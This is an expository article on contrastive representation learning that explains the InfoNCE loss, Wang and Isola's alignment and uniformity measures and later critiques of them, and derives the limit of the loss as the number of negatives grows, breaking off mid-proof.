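# Alignment and Uniformity in Contrastive Learning, and the Limit of Infinitely Many Negatives

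## What contrastive learning trains and how its embeddings are judged

Contrastive learning trains a neural network, the encoder, without human labels. The encoder turns inputs such as images or sentences into vectors called embeddings. Training pulls together the embeddings of two inputs that count as similar, usually two altered copies of one image, and pushes apart the embeddings of unrelated inputs. Engineers then use the embeddings for search, clustering or classification. One of the most popular loss functions for contrastive learning is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced and named in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) lists it as a fundamental ingredient of SimCLR and MoCo, two systems for images, and of CLIP, which pairs images with text. The text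 embedding models in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) also use InfoNCE, in all three stages of their contrastive training.

In *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, Wang and Isola (2020) attributed the usefulness of contrastive embeddings to two properties: alignment, meaning that similar inputs get nearby embeddings, and uniformity, meaning that the embeddings as a whole spread evenly over a sphere. Their argument starts from a theorem about InfoNCE as the number of unrelated inputs goes to infinity.

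### One image through a training step

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, a training loop that makes two copies of each image in a batch of N. The program randomly alters each copy by cropping out a region and resizing it, distorting the colours, and blurring the result. If the image is a photograph of a dog, one copy might show the dog's head with a green cast, and the other its back and tail in near-grey. These random changes are called augmentations, and the two copies form a positive pair.

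A ResNet-50 (a standard image network) turns each copy into 2,048 numbers, and a small second network, the projection head, reduces these to a vector of 128. The program then divides the vector by its length, which places it on the unit sphere in m = 128 dimensions. Wang and Isola use f, the encoder, to mean the whole process from the input to this unit-length vector.

The similarity of two embeddings is their dot product, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the embeddings coincide and −1 when they are at opposite points of the sphere. The program computes the similarity of the first dog copy, the anchor, to the second copy and to every other augmented image in the batch. Those other images are the negatives. The loss is small when the anchor is much more similar to the second copy than to the negatives. The program computes this loss with each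 copy in the batch as the anchor, averages the 2N losses, and uses gradient descent to adjust the weights of both networks so that the average falls.

For M negatives, the InfoNCE loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(f;\tau,M)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{e^{f(x)^{\top}f(y)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^{\top}f(y)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{f(x_i^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the anchor and $y$ its partner, a pair drawn from the distribution of positive pairs, $p_{\mathrm{pos}}$. The negatives $x_1^-,\dots,x_M^-$ are independent draws from the data distribution, $p_{\mathrm{data}}$. The number τ > 0 is the temperature, the logarithm is natural, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all these draws. Wang and Isola assume that swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves the probability of a pair unchanged, and that each member of a pair, taken alone, follows $p_{\mathrm{data}}$. (Their own formula compares the negatives with $f(y)$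 instead of $f(x)$. Given the symmetry, the average is the same.)

The fraction is a softmax, which gives the probability that a classifier with these scores assigns to the true partner among M + 1 candidates. The loss is therefore that classifier's cross-entropy. For example, if the positive has similarity 0.8 and three negatives have similarities 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, then at τ = 0.1 the positive gets a probability of 0.992 and the loss is 0.008. At τ = 1, the same embeddings give a probability of 0.40 and a loss of 0.90. If an encoder collapses and gives every input the same embedding, all the similarities are equal and the loss is log(M + 1), the same as assigning every candidate equal probability.

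The temperature also determines which negatives matter. The gradient pushes the anchor away from each negative in proportion to that negative's share of the softmax, so a negative at similarity 0.3 is weighted $e^{0.2/\tau}$ times as much as one at 0.1. That ratio is 1.2 at τ = 1 and 7.4 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.02, the setting in *Giga-Embeddings*, it is about 22,000, so only the nearest negatives have much effect.

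### Why the vectors have length 1, and where negatives come from

If embeddings weren't divided by their length, training could lower the loss without changing any of the angles between them. Multiplying all the embeddings by 10 multiplies every dot product by 100, which has the same effect as dividing τ by 100. Wherever the positive already scores higher than the negatives, this pushes the softmax towards certainty and the loss falls almost to zero. *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017) described a related problem in face recognition, where training on batches of uneven quality lowered the softmax loss by lengthening the vectors of easy photographs while neglecting the hard ones. The remedy was to fix the length of the vectors. On the unit sphere, the exponents in InfoNCE stay between −1/τ and 1/τ, and with τ fixed, the loss falls only if the angles change.

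The formula's negatives are independent draws from the data, but encoding thousands of fresh images for each anchor would take a lot of computation. SimCLR instead uses the other 2(N − 1) augmented copies in the batch as negatives, which gives 16,382 at its largest batch size, 8,192. M is therefore limited by how large a batch fits in the machines' memory. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) avoids this limit with a queue. Its system, MoCo, stores the embeddings of recent batches, adding the newest batch at each step and dropping the oldest, and so reaches 65,536 negatives with batches of only 256 images.

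However, the stored embeddings come from slightly outdated weights. MoCo therefore computes them with a second encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the first encoder's weights and keep 99.9% of their old value at each step. When He and colleagues removed the averaging, the training loss oscillated and never converged.

Neither scheme checks what a negative shows. If the batch holds a second dog, that dog is a negative for the first. (The pretraining stage in *Giga-Embeddings* does mask false negatives where it detects them.)

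### The linear probe and the puzzle it raises

Researchers judge a trained encoder mostly with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder's weights, train a linear classifier on its embeddings of a labelled dataset, and report the classifier's accuracy on images it was not trained on. A linear classifier has only flat boundaries, so it succeeds only where the classes are already close to linearly separable. Placing embeddings on a sphere helps because, as Wang and Isola point out, a class whose embeddings cluster tightly enough forms a cap, which a single plane can separate from the rest of the sphere.

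The linear probe measures how accessible information is in the features, which can differ from how much information they contain. Van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder on speech and tested how well classifiers could identify 41 phones, the basic sounds of speech, from its features. A linear classifier reached 64.6% accuracy, and a classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5% on the same features.

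Random guessing would score 0.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes. With a ResNet-50, MoCo scored 60.6%, as reported by He and colleagues, and SimCLR scored 69.3%, as reported by Chen and colleagues. SimCLR with a network four times as wide reached 76.5%, matching a ResNet-50 trained on the labels from the start.

These probes use a layer earlier than the one the loss acts on. In SimCLR, the classifier takes as input the 2,048 numbers that enter the projection head, and Chen and colleagues found that this layer performed more than 10% better than the head's output. Alignment and uniformity, however, describe the head's output on the sphere.

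The accuracies are surprising because the loss uses no labels. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) asked in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination* whether a network can learn features that capture the similarity between images if its only task is to tell individual images apart. The task seems to work against this because it treats each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images as its own class, so two photographs of dogs are negatives for each other just as a dog and a truck are. After training, a flat boundary can still separate the dogs from the trucks.

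Skill at the contrastive task does not explain this either. Chen and colleagues scored several encoders both on picking out the positive among 4,096 examples and on the ImageNet probe:

| Vectors of length 1? | τ | Picks the positive | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.05 | 90.5% | 59.7% |
| Yes | 0.1 | 87.8% | 64.4% |
| Yes | 0.5 | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| Yes | 1 | 59.1% | 58.0% |
| No | 10 | 91.7% | 57.2% |
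| No | 100 | 92.1% | 57.0% |

The encoders without normalisation did best on the contrastive task and worst on the probe, which is experimental evidence for normalising. Similarly, no single type of augmentation gave good embeddings, even when the network could identify the positives almost perfectly. With cropping alone, for instance, two crops of one image tend to share a colour histogram, so the network can solve the task by matching histograms without learning what the image shows.

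### The explanation from mutual information

The usual explanation before 2020 came from information theory. The mutual information of two random variables measures how much one of them reveals about the other:

$$I(X;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right]$$

It is zero when they are independent. Van den Oord and colleagues connected it to the loss as follows. Suppose one of M + 1 candidates is the true partner of $x$ and the rest are random draws. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $y_j$ is the partner equals its density ratio, $p(y_j\mid x)/p(y_j)$, divided by the sum of that ratio over all the candidates. The softmax in InfoNCE has the same form, so the best possible scores are those whose exponentials are proportional to the density ratio, and the average logarithm of that ratio over true pairs is the mutual information. From this follows a bound, which Wu,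 Wu and Huang (2021), in *Rethinking InfoNCE*, write in terms of the number of negatives:

$$I(X;Y)\;\geq\;\log(M+1)-\mathcal{L}$$

Lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the information the two views share, and the bound tightens as the number of negatives, M, grows. This suggested that good embeddings keep what the two views have in common, and that extra negatives help because they tighten the bound.

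The loss is never negative, so the lower bound on mutual information cannot exceed log(M + 1), which is 16 bits even with MoCo's queue. In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) found more generally that existing lower bounds have either high bias or high variance when the mutual information is large.

An inaccurate estimate of mutual information might still be a good training signal. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) presented more damaging evidence, about mutual information itself, in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. They cut MNIST handwritten digits into top and bottom halves, trained an encoder for each half to maximise a bound on the mutual information between the two embeddings, and ran a linear probe on the embedding of the top half. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of that half gets about 85%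 accuracy.

In one experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used encoders that were invertible by design. An invertible map loses no information, so the mutual information was at its maximum whatever the weights were. Probe accuracy still rose during training. They then trained an encoder of the same design to make linear classification as hard as possible, and accuracy fell below that of raw pixels, although the mutual information was still at its maximum. Mutual information therefore cannot explain why some of these encoders were better than others.

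They also varied the critic, the function that scores a pair of embeddings. A more flexible critic allows a tighter bound. With a small neural network as the critic, the probe barely beat raw pixels, while a simple bilinear critic did clearly better despite its looser bound. This pattern of a tighter bound with worse embeddings appeared on a different lower bound, known as NWJ. For InfoNCE, the bound was close to its ceiling with every critic, though the neural-network critic again gave worse embeddings. Wang and Isola cite the result as showing that a tighter bound "often" leads to worse performance, but experiments on half-digits support only the claim that it can.

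The encoder's architecture also mattered. Tschannen and colleagues trained a convolutional and a fully connected encoder to the same value of the bound, and the convolutional one gave clearly better embeddings, even though both scored about 94% when trained with labels.

Later work has strengthened this conclusion. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) showed that when the true mutual information is 2 bits, the InfoNCE estimate can be at most about 1.19 bits with 3 negatives and 1.93 bits with 63. They added a class for the case in which no candidate is the positive, which made the estimates much more accurate but did not improve the embeddings. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the probe scored 65.74% with the extra class and 65.98% without it.

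### The account by alignment and uniformity

Because the mutual-information interpretation of InfoNCE had failed, Wang and Isola set the bound aside and studied what minimising the loss does to the embeddings. In their account, as the number of negatives approaches infinity, minimising InfoNCE amounts to bringing the embeddings of positive pairs together while spreading all embeddings evenly over the unit sphere. They argue that such embeddings work well for downstream tasks because they discard the differences that augmentation introduces and preserve as much other information about the data as possible.

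This combines three claims that need different kinds of support. The claim about the loss is a theorem, which states that InfoNCE minus log M converges to the sum of an alignment term and a uniformity term as the number of negatives M goes to infinity. The claim that the two properties track accuracy is statistical. Across more than 500 image and text encoders, Wang and Isola found that measures of the two properties "strongly agree" with downstream performance. The claim that the properties explain the accuracy is causal. To test this, they fine-tuned an encoder that had been trained at a poor temperature, and its accuracy rose when they optimised both properties but fell when they optimised only one.

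The theorem doesn't support the other two claims. The loss doesn't refer to classes, so the mathematics allows an encoder to reach the minimum of the limiting loss while scattering the embeddings of dogs at random over the sphere.

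## How alignment and uniformity are defined and measured

Wang and Isola gave each property a loss, which falls as an encoder comes closer to having the property. The alignment loss takes the distance between the two embeddings of a positive pair, raises it to a power α > 0, and averages over positive pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}(f;\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\mathrm{pos}}}\left[\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert_2^{\alpha}\right]$$

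Alignment is perfect and the loss is zero when the two embeddings coincide for almost every positive pair. The power α controls how much weight the loss gives to pairs that are far apart. Suppose one encoder puts every positive pair 0.5 apart, while another puts half the pairs at distance 0 and half at distance 1. With α = 1, both encoders have a loss of 0.5. With α = 2, the first has a loss of 0.25 and the second still has a loss of 0.5.

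The usual choice is α = 2. On the unit sphere, the squared distance between u and v is 2 − 2u·v, so the alignment loss is 2 minus twice the mean cosine similarity of positive pairs. The loss ranges from 0 to 4, and an encoder that scatters the two members of each pair independently over the sphere has a loss of 2. In *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and measured a loss of 0.47, which corresponds to a mean cosine similarity of about 0.77.

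A collapsed encoder also has an alignment loss of zero, so alignment alone cannot tell a good encoder from a useless one. The uniformity loss compares random pairs instead, with x and y drawn independently from the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{uniform}}(f;t)=\log\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\left[e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert_2^2}\right],\qquad t>0$$

### A repulsion that fades with distance

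The function inside the average, $G_t(u,v)=e^{-t\lVert u-v\rVert^2}$, is the Gaussian kernel, which acts like the potential energy of two particles that repel each other. At t = 2, the usual setting, the energy is 1 when the embeddings coincide, 0.14 when they are 60° apart, 0.018 at a right angle and 0.0003 at opposite points. Lowering the average energy therefore means moving close pairs apart, since distant pairs contribute little to the average.

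The strength of the repulsion between two points on the sphere is the slope of their energy with respect to the angle between them. At t = 2, the repulsion is strongest at about 28° and falls to a sixteenth of its peak at 90°. It is zero when the points coincide, so a fully collapsed encoder gets no gradient from this loss, though even the slightest spread produces a gradient again. A larger t shortens the range of the repulsion. Since $G_t(u,v)=e^{2t\,u\cdot v}e^{-2t}$, the kernel is, up to a constant factor, the exponential in InfoNCE at temperature τ = 1/(2t), so t = 2 corresponds to τ = 0.25.

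Taking the logarithm of the average energy does not change which encoder minimizes it. The logarithm divides the gradient by the average energy, which keeps the gradient from becoming too small as the embeddings spread out.

### Why only the uniform distribution reaches the minimum

The mean dot product of random pairs is a simpler measure, but every distribution with mean zero minimises it, however uneven, because it equals the squared length of the mean embedding. The mean squared distance between pairs has the same defect.

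Three arrangements on the circle (m = 2), with t = 1, show how the loss varies. If all the embeddings sit at one point, every pair has energy 1, and the loss is log 1 = 0. If half sit at one point and half at the opposite point, a random pair coincides half the time, with energy 1, and is otherwise at squared distance 4, with energy $e^{-4}$ ≈ 0.018. The average energy is 0.509, so the loss is −0.675. For the uniform distribution, integrating over the angle gives an average energy of 0.309.

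| Arrangement on the circle | Mean dot product | Mean energy | Uniformity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at one point | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half at each of two opposite points | 0 | 0.509 | −0.675 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0.309 | −1.176 |

The mean dot product cannot tell the last two apart. The Gaussian kernel can because its power series contains every power of the dot product s = u·v:

$$e^{2ts}=1+2ts+2t^2s^2+\tfrac{4}{3}t^3s^3+\dots$$

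The average of the dot product s over random pairs depends only on the mean of the embeddings. The average of s² depends on their second moments, which describe how much they vary along each direction, and the averages of higher powers depend on higher moments.

The proof that nothing except the uniform distribution reaches the minimum is short. Write I[μ] for the mean energy of a distribution μ on the sphere, and σ for the uniform distribution. Because σ looks the same from every point, the average energy between a fixed point and a draw from σ is some constant c, whichever point it is. So the mean energy between μ and σ is c, and so is that of σ with itself. Now take the difference μ − σ, which is positive where μ puts too much weight and negative where it puts too little. Expanding its energy as one expands a square gives

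$$I[\mu-\sigma]=I[\mu]-2c+c=I[\mu]-c$$

The Gaussian kernel is strictly positive definite, so the left side is positive unless μ and σ are the same. Hence I[μ] is at least c, and equals c only when μ is the uniform distribution. Wang and Isola also show that the best arrangements of N points approach the uniform distribution as N grows.

The left side is the square of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two distributions. Without the logarithm, the uniformity loss is therefore the squared distance from the uniform distribution plus a constant. *Expanding SPHERE-JEPA* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity for other kernels that depend only on the angle.

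Wang and Isola also plotted CIFAR-10 images using networks that map each image to a point on the circle. They compared an untrained network, one trained with labels, and one trained contrastively with 256 negatives. The contrastive network spread the images most evenly and placed positive pairs close together.

### The range of the loss and its estimate from a batch

The uniformity loss is at most 0, and only a collapsed encoder scores 0. Its floor depends on the dimension:

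$$-2t+\log\,{}_0F_1\!\left(;\tfrac{m}{2};t^2\right),\qquad {}_0F_1(;a;z)=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{z^n}{a(a+1)\cdots(a+n-1)\,n!}$$

As m grows, every term of the series after the first shrinks to zero, and the minimum falls towards −2t. At t = 2, where the limit is −4, the minimum is −1.575 on the circle and −3.938 in 128 dimensions. The minimum approaches this limit because random directions in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The dot product of two independent uniform vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m, or 0.09 in 128 dimensions, so almost every pair has squared distance close to 2 and energy close to $e^{-2t}$. Scores are therefore comparable only between encoders with the same t and a similar m.

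In practice, the average is taken over pairs from a batch of B embeddings, with or without each embedding's pairing with itself. If self-pairs are included, the average over all B² pairs gives the exact loss of the distribution that puts weight 1/B on each embedding in the batch, so the estimate cannot fall below the floor. But the B self-pairs all have energy 1, which biases the estimate upwards. For 256 embeddings drawn uniformly in 128 dimensions, the estimate at t = 2 is about −3.76 instead of −3.94.

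Wang and Isola's published code leaves out self-pairs. This removes the bias from the mean energy, but the result is no longer the loss of any distribution, and it can fall below the floor. For example, if a batch consists of two opposite points on the circle and t = 1, the only pair has energy $e^{-4}$, so the estimate is −4, while the floor is −1.176. Counting self-pairs gives −0.675 for the same two points. A well-spread batch can therefore score better than perfect uniformity. The tightest lower bound that holds for every batch size and dimension is −4t.

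### Perfect and attainable are different

An encoder is perfectly uniform if its embeddings of the data are uniformly distributed on the sphere. Wang and Isola point out that such encoders exist when the input has at least m − 1 dimensions and the data have a bounded density, but that real data may not meet these conditions. For example, if images vary in fewer independent directions than the sphere has dimensions, a smooth map can't spread them over the whole sphere.

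Practical training uses a finite dataset, so no encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity. Suppose each positive pair consists of two augmentations of one image from a dataset of N images. Perfect alignment maps all augmentations of an image to the same vector, so the embeddings occupy at most N points. A distribution on finitely many points cannot be uniform over the hypersphere.

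For a large dataset, this impossibility barely raises the uniformity loss. If an encoder gave each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images its own random point on the sphere, two random draws would pick the same image less than once in a million times. In 128 dimensions at t = 2, the loss computed from the expected mean energy would be within 0.0001 of the floor. Trained encoders miss both optima mostly because it is hard to find a network that maps images this way. The SimCLR encoder with an alignment loss of 0.47 had a uniformity loss of −3.75.

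### Dimensional collapse and the Wasserstein measure

The most developed criticism of the uniformity loss concerns dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings vary along only some of the m available directions. Fang and colleagues proposed four requirements for a measure of uniformity. Reordering the embeddings or duplicating the whole set should leave the score unchanged. Repeating every coordinate, or appending coordinates that are always zero, should make it worse. They proved that the Gaussian measure meets only the reordering requirement.

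Some of these failures are more serious than others. Duplicating the set changes the score only because their formula leaves out self-pairs but counts the pairs formed by each embedding and its copy, which are at distance zero. If self-pairs are included, duplication leaves the score unchanged. Repeating the coordinates improves the score because the vectors in their proof grow to length √2. Rescaling them to length 1 restores the original distances and the original score, which still fails the requirement.

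Appending zeros to every embedding also leaves all distances unchanged. Points distributed uniformly on a circle therefore keep their uniformity score of −1.176 (t = 1) when the circle becomes the equator of an ordinary sphere, although they now cover almost none of the surface. The lowest possible score drops to −1.405 on the sphere, so comparing the score with this minimum reveals the collapse.

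In high dimension this gap nearly closes. If the embeddings spread evenly over k directions, the average of s² is 1/k, and its term in the series is tiny when k is large. With 256 dimensions and t = 2, the minimum is −3.969. Embeddings that use only 51 of the dimensions, a collapse of 80%, still score −3.844. This difference of 0.125, on a scale of almost 4, explains why Fang and colleagues found the measure "almost unchanged" in simulations with 80% of the coordinates set to zero. Raising t makes the measure somewhat more sensitive. At t = 8, the largest value that Wang and Isola tried, the same collapse raises the score by 1.9 on a scale of about 16.

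Their replacement is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability mass to turn one distribution into another. In high dimension, each coordinate of a uniform point on the sphere is close to a normal variable with variance 1/m. Fang and colleagues therefore treat both the target and the embeddings as Gaussian, for which the distance has a closed form in the mean μ and covariance Σ of the embeddings:

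$$\mathcal{W}_2=\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+1+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)-\tfrac{2}{\sqrt m}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{1/2})}$$

For vectors of length 1, ‖μ‖² and tr(Σ) add up to 1, so the formula reduces to $\sqrt{2-2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{1/2})/\sqrt m}$. Here $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{1/2})$ is the sum of the standard deviations along the principal directions of the embeddings. For embeddings spread evenly over k of m dimensions, the score is $\sqrt{2-2\sqrt{k/m}}$, which depends only on the fraction of dimensions in use. If 80% of the dimensions collapse, the score rises from 0 to 1.05, out of a maximum of 1.41.

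The two uniformity measures also differ on trained encoders. On CIFAR-100, Fang and colleagues trained an improved version of MoCo once with each measure as an extra loss. The two encoders scored almost the same on the Gaussian measure, −3.81 and −3.86, but 0.98 and 0.28 on the Wasserstein measure. The one trained with the Wasserstein term also had higher linear-probe accuracy, 63.7% against 61.2%, although its positive pairs were further apart. For Barlow Twins and Zero-CL, which already decorrelate the coordinates of the embedding, the extra term added less than 0.3 points.

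The weakness of this measure is that it depends only on the mean and covariance of the embeddings. If a quarter of the embeddings lie at each corner of a square on the circle, the mean is zero and the variance is the same in every direction, so $\mathcal{W}_2$ is exactly 0, its score for perfect uniformity. The same happens in 128 dimensions if an encoder divides the images equally among the 256 points where the coordinate axes meet the unit sphere. The Gaussian measure does distinguish this case from perfect uniformity, but only slightly, with a value of −3.81 against a minimum of −3.94.

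### Comparing the similarities of random pairs

Koromilas, Bouritsas and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Mini-Batch and Asymptotic Analysis in Contrastive Learning*, criticize the uniformity loss for depending on one particular kernel and a choice of t. Their measure, which needs neither, compares the distribution of dot products between random pairs of embeddings with the distribution that uniform embeddings would produce, whose density is proportional to $(1-s^2)^{(m-3)/2}$. The score is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two, which is the area between their cumulative distribution functions.

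The two measures are linked by an inequality: the mean energy exceeds its minimum by at most 2t times this distance. So a distance of zero guarantees perfect uniformity, while a uniformity loss near its floor does not guarantee a small distance. Adding the square to the three earlier arrangements shows how the measures differ on the circle:

| Arrangement on the circle | Uniformity loss (t = 1) | Fang and colleagues | Koromilas and colleagues |
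|---|---|---|---|
| All at one point | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Two opposite points | −0.675 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Four corners of a square | −1.132 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Uniform | −1.176 | 0 | 0 |

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Koromilas and colleagues found that their measure and the Gaussian one mostly agreed. The two disagreed at temperatures of 0.07, 0.1 and 0.2, where the new measure rated SimCLR as less uniform than a close variant of it. SimCLR was also less accurate than the variant at these temperatures. For dimensional collapse, the new measure is a modest improvement. It gives the case of 51 dimensions out of 256 a score of about 0.06, on a scale where full collapse scores 1.

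### Successors from 2025 and 2026

In *T-REGS*, Mordacq, Loiseaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the measure of Fang and colleagues is computationally demanding, and that its matrix square roots make it prone to numerical instability. They also argue that methods that control only the covariance miss places where the embeddings bunch together. The square shows that this objection applies to $\mathcal{W}_2$ too. Their own measure is the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that connects all the embeddings in a batch. Bunched points need only short links, so a long tree indicates that the embeddings are well spread. For many points drawn with density p on the sphere, the length is proportional to the integral of $p^{(m-2)/(m-1)}$, which only the uniform density maximises.

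In a simulation with 10,000 points in 1,024 dimensions, the tree length responded to dimensional collapse about as strongly as the Wasserstein measure did. Adding the tree length as an extra loss to BYOL, a method that trains without negatives, raised probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.7% to 65.7%. The Wasserstein term raised it to 65.2%, and the Gaussian term lowered it to 62.7%.

Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026), in *SPHERE-JEPA*, instead project the embeddings onto random directions. A distribution on the sphere is uniform exactly when its projection onto every direction has density proportional to $(1-s^2)^{(m-3)/2}$, so one-dimensional tests on many directions can replace a test in m dimensions. They also give a reason for wanting uniformity. Among the distributions they consider, the uniform one on the sphere minimises the worst-case bias of three simple predictors trained on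 the embeddings (nearest neighbours, ridge regression and kernel ridge regression). However, the worst case is taken over a whole class of target functions, and the labels people care about may be very different from the hardest function in that class. The guarantee also does not extend to fine-tuning the encoder.

In *Expanding SPHERE-JEPA*, a follow-up from the same group, Nicollier and colleagues averaged the projection test exactly over all directions. The result was again a mean pairwise kernel minus a constant, the form that Wang and Isola's loss has before the logarithm. Removing the noise from random directions raised linear probe accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, from 71.2% to 72.2%.

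They also tried a measure that takes the logarithm separately for each embedding before averaging. It reached only 67.7% on ImageNet-100 but was the best at retrieving individual textures from collections without classes, at 95.3% against 92.0% for the runner-up. The uniformity term had ten times as much weight in these runs as in the others, so the measure may not fully explain these results.

One kernel keeps only the two lowest frequencies on the sphere, so it detects departures from uniformity in the mean and second moments but misses all others, including the square. It scored 72.3% on ImageNet-100, while a kernel that responds to all moments scored 72.2%, so sensitivity to finer departures from uniformity made no visible difference on that dataset.

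None of these measures has replaced the original Gaussian uniformity loss. *IConE* (2026), which proposes a way to prevent collapse without large batches, still reports it. The paper also reports the effective rank, a separate check for dimensional collapse computed from the singular values of the centred embeddings. The effective rank is 1 when all the variation lies along a single direction and m when the variation is equal in all m directions.

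## The loss with infinitely many negatives, derived step by step

Theorem 1 in Wang and Isola connects InfoNCE to alignment and uniformity. For a fixed encoder and a fixed temperature τ, as the number of negatives M grows,

$$\lim_{M\to\infty}\big[\mathcal{L}(f;\tau,M)-\log M\big]=-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\mathrm{pos}}}\!\left[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\!\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\!\left[e^{f(x^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\right]\right]$$

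The first term depends only on positive pairs and the second only on random pairs. The loss has no finite limit, because picking the positive gets harder with more candidates. It grows like log M for every encoder, so subtracting log M doesn't change which encoder has the lowest loss.

### From a softmax to an average

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, and the logarithm of the numerator in InfoNCE cancels its exponential. The loss therefore splits into two parts:

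$$\mathcal{L}(f;\tau,M)=-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\Big(e^{f(x)^{\top}f(y)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{f(x_i^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\Big)\right]$$

The first part is already the first term of the theorem. Subtracting log M from the second part amounts to dividing by M inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}e^{f(x)^{\top}f(y)/\tau}+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{f(x_i^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\Big)\right]$$

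Now hold one positive pair fixed and let only the negatives vary. No similarity exceeds 1, so the positive contributes at most $e^{1/\tau}/M$, which goes to zero. This is why the positive drops out of the denominator. It is a single candidate, and its exponential stays the same size while the number of negatives grows. What remains is an average of M independent draws of one bounded quantity. By the law of large numbers, this average converges with probability 1 to its mean, which depends on the anchor:

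$$Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x^-\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\left[e^{f(x^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\right]$$

For each fixed pair, the logarithm therefore converges to log Z(x). The theorem also takes an expectation over pairs, and the limit of an expectation is not always the expectation of the limit. The embeddings have length 1, so every exponential lies between $e^{-1/\tau}$ and $e^{1/\tau}$, and the logarithm stays between −1/τ and 1/τ + log 2 for every M. Because these bounds don't depend on M, dominated convergence permits exchanging the limit and the expectation. The result is the expectation of log Z(x), the second term of the theorem.

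This argument also holds for a finite dataset. The negatives are independent draws, so the same image can appear many times among them, and M can exceed the number of images.

### The limit in terms of the two measures

As in the last section, squared distances can replace the dot products, and the Gaussian kernel with t = 1/(2τ) can replace the exponential. This leaves a constant of −1/τ in the first term and +1/τ in the second. They cancel, and the limiting loss becomes

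$$\mathcal{L}_\infty(f;\tau)=t\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}(f;2)+\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\left[G_t(f(x),f(x^-))\right]\right],\qquad t=\frac{1}{2\tau}$$

The first term is the alignment loss with weight t. The second is the uniformity loss, except that the logarithm comes before the average over anchors. The temperature sets both the weight of alignment and the range of the repulsion, so InfoNCE users cannot choose them separately.

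For the three arrangements on the circle from the last section, suppose that τ = 0.5, so that t = 1, and that all positive pairs coincide, so that the alignment term is zero. In each arrangement, every embedding has the same mean energy with the others, so taking the logarithm before or after the outer average gives the same result. The limiting loss falls as the embeddings spread out, from 0 for the collapsed encoder to −0.675 for two opposite points and −1.176 for the uniform distribution.

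Suppose every cat is at one of the two opposite points and every dog is at the other. A linear probe would classify these embeddings perfectly. An encoder that instead gives each image its own place, evenly spaced around the circle, still has a loss 0.50 lower. Eight equally spaced points are enough to match the uniform distribution's loss of −1.176 to three decimals. Lowering the temperature widens the difference between the two clusters and the uniform distribution. At τ = 0.07, the loss is −0.693 for the two clusters and −2.240 for the uniform distribution.

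### Why uniform encoders minimise the second term

The first term is easy to minimise, since it reaches its lowest value, −1/τ, exactly when alignment is perfect.

The second term takes more work. The proof in the last section expanded the mean energy like a square, which is possible because the energy is quadratic in the distribution of embeddings. A logarithm inside the outer average destroys that structure. For a distribution μ on the sphere, write

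$$U_\mu(u)=\int G_t(u,v)\,d\mu(v),\qquad F(\mu)=\int\log U_\mu(u)\,d\mu(u)$$

The potential $U_\mu(u)$ is the mean energy between $u$ and a random embedding, and $F$ is the quantity to minimise. Wang and Isola first show that a minimiser of $F$ exists, then that its potential is constant on its support, and finally that this constant potential reduces the problem to minimising the Gaussian energy.

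By compactness, some distribution on the sphere minimizes F. Any sequence of distributions whose F values approach the infimum has a subsequence that converges to a distribution on the sphere. F equals the infimum at that limit because the kernel is continuous and the potential never falls below $e^{-4t}$, which keeps the logarithm finite.

For the constant potential, let μ be a minimiser and move a small fraction of its mass to a point v. The rate at which F changes is

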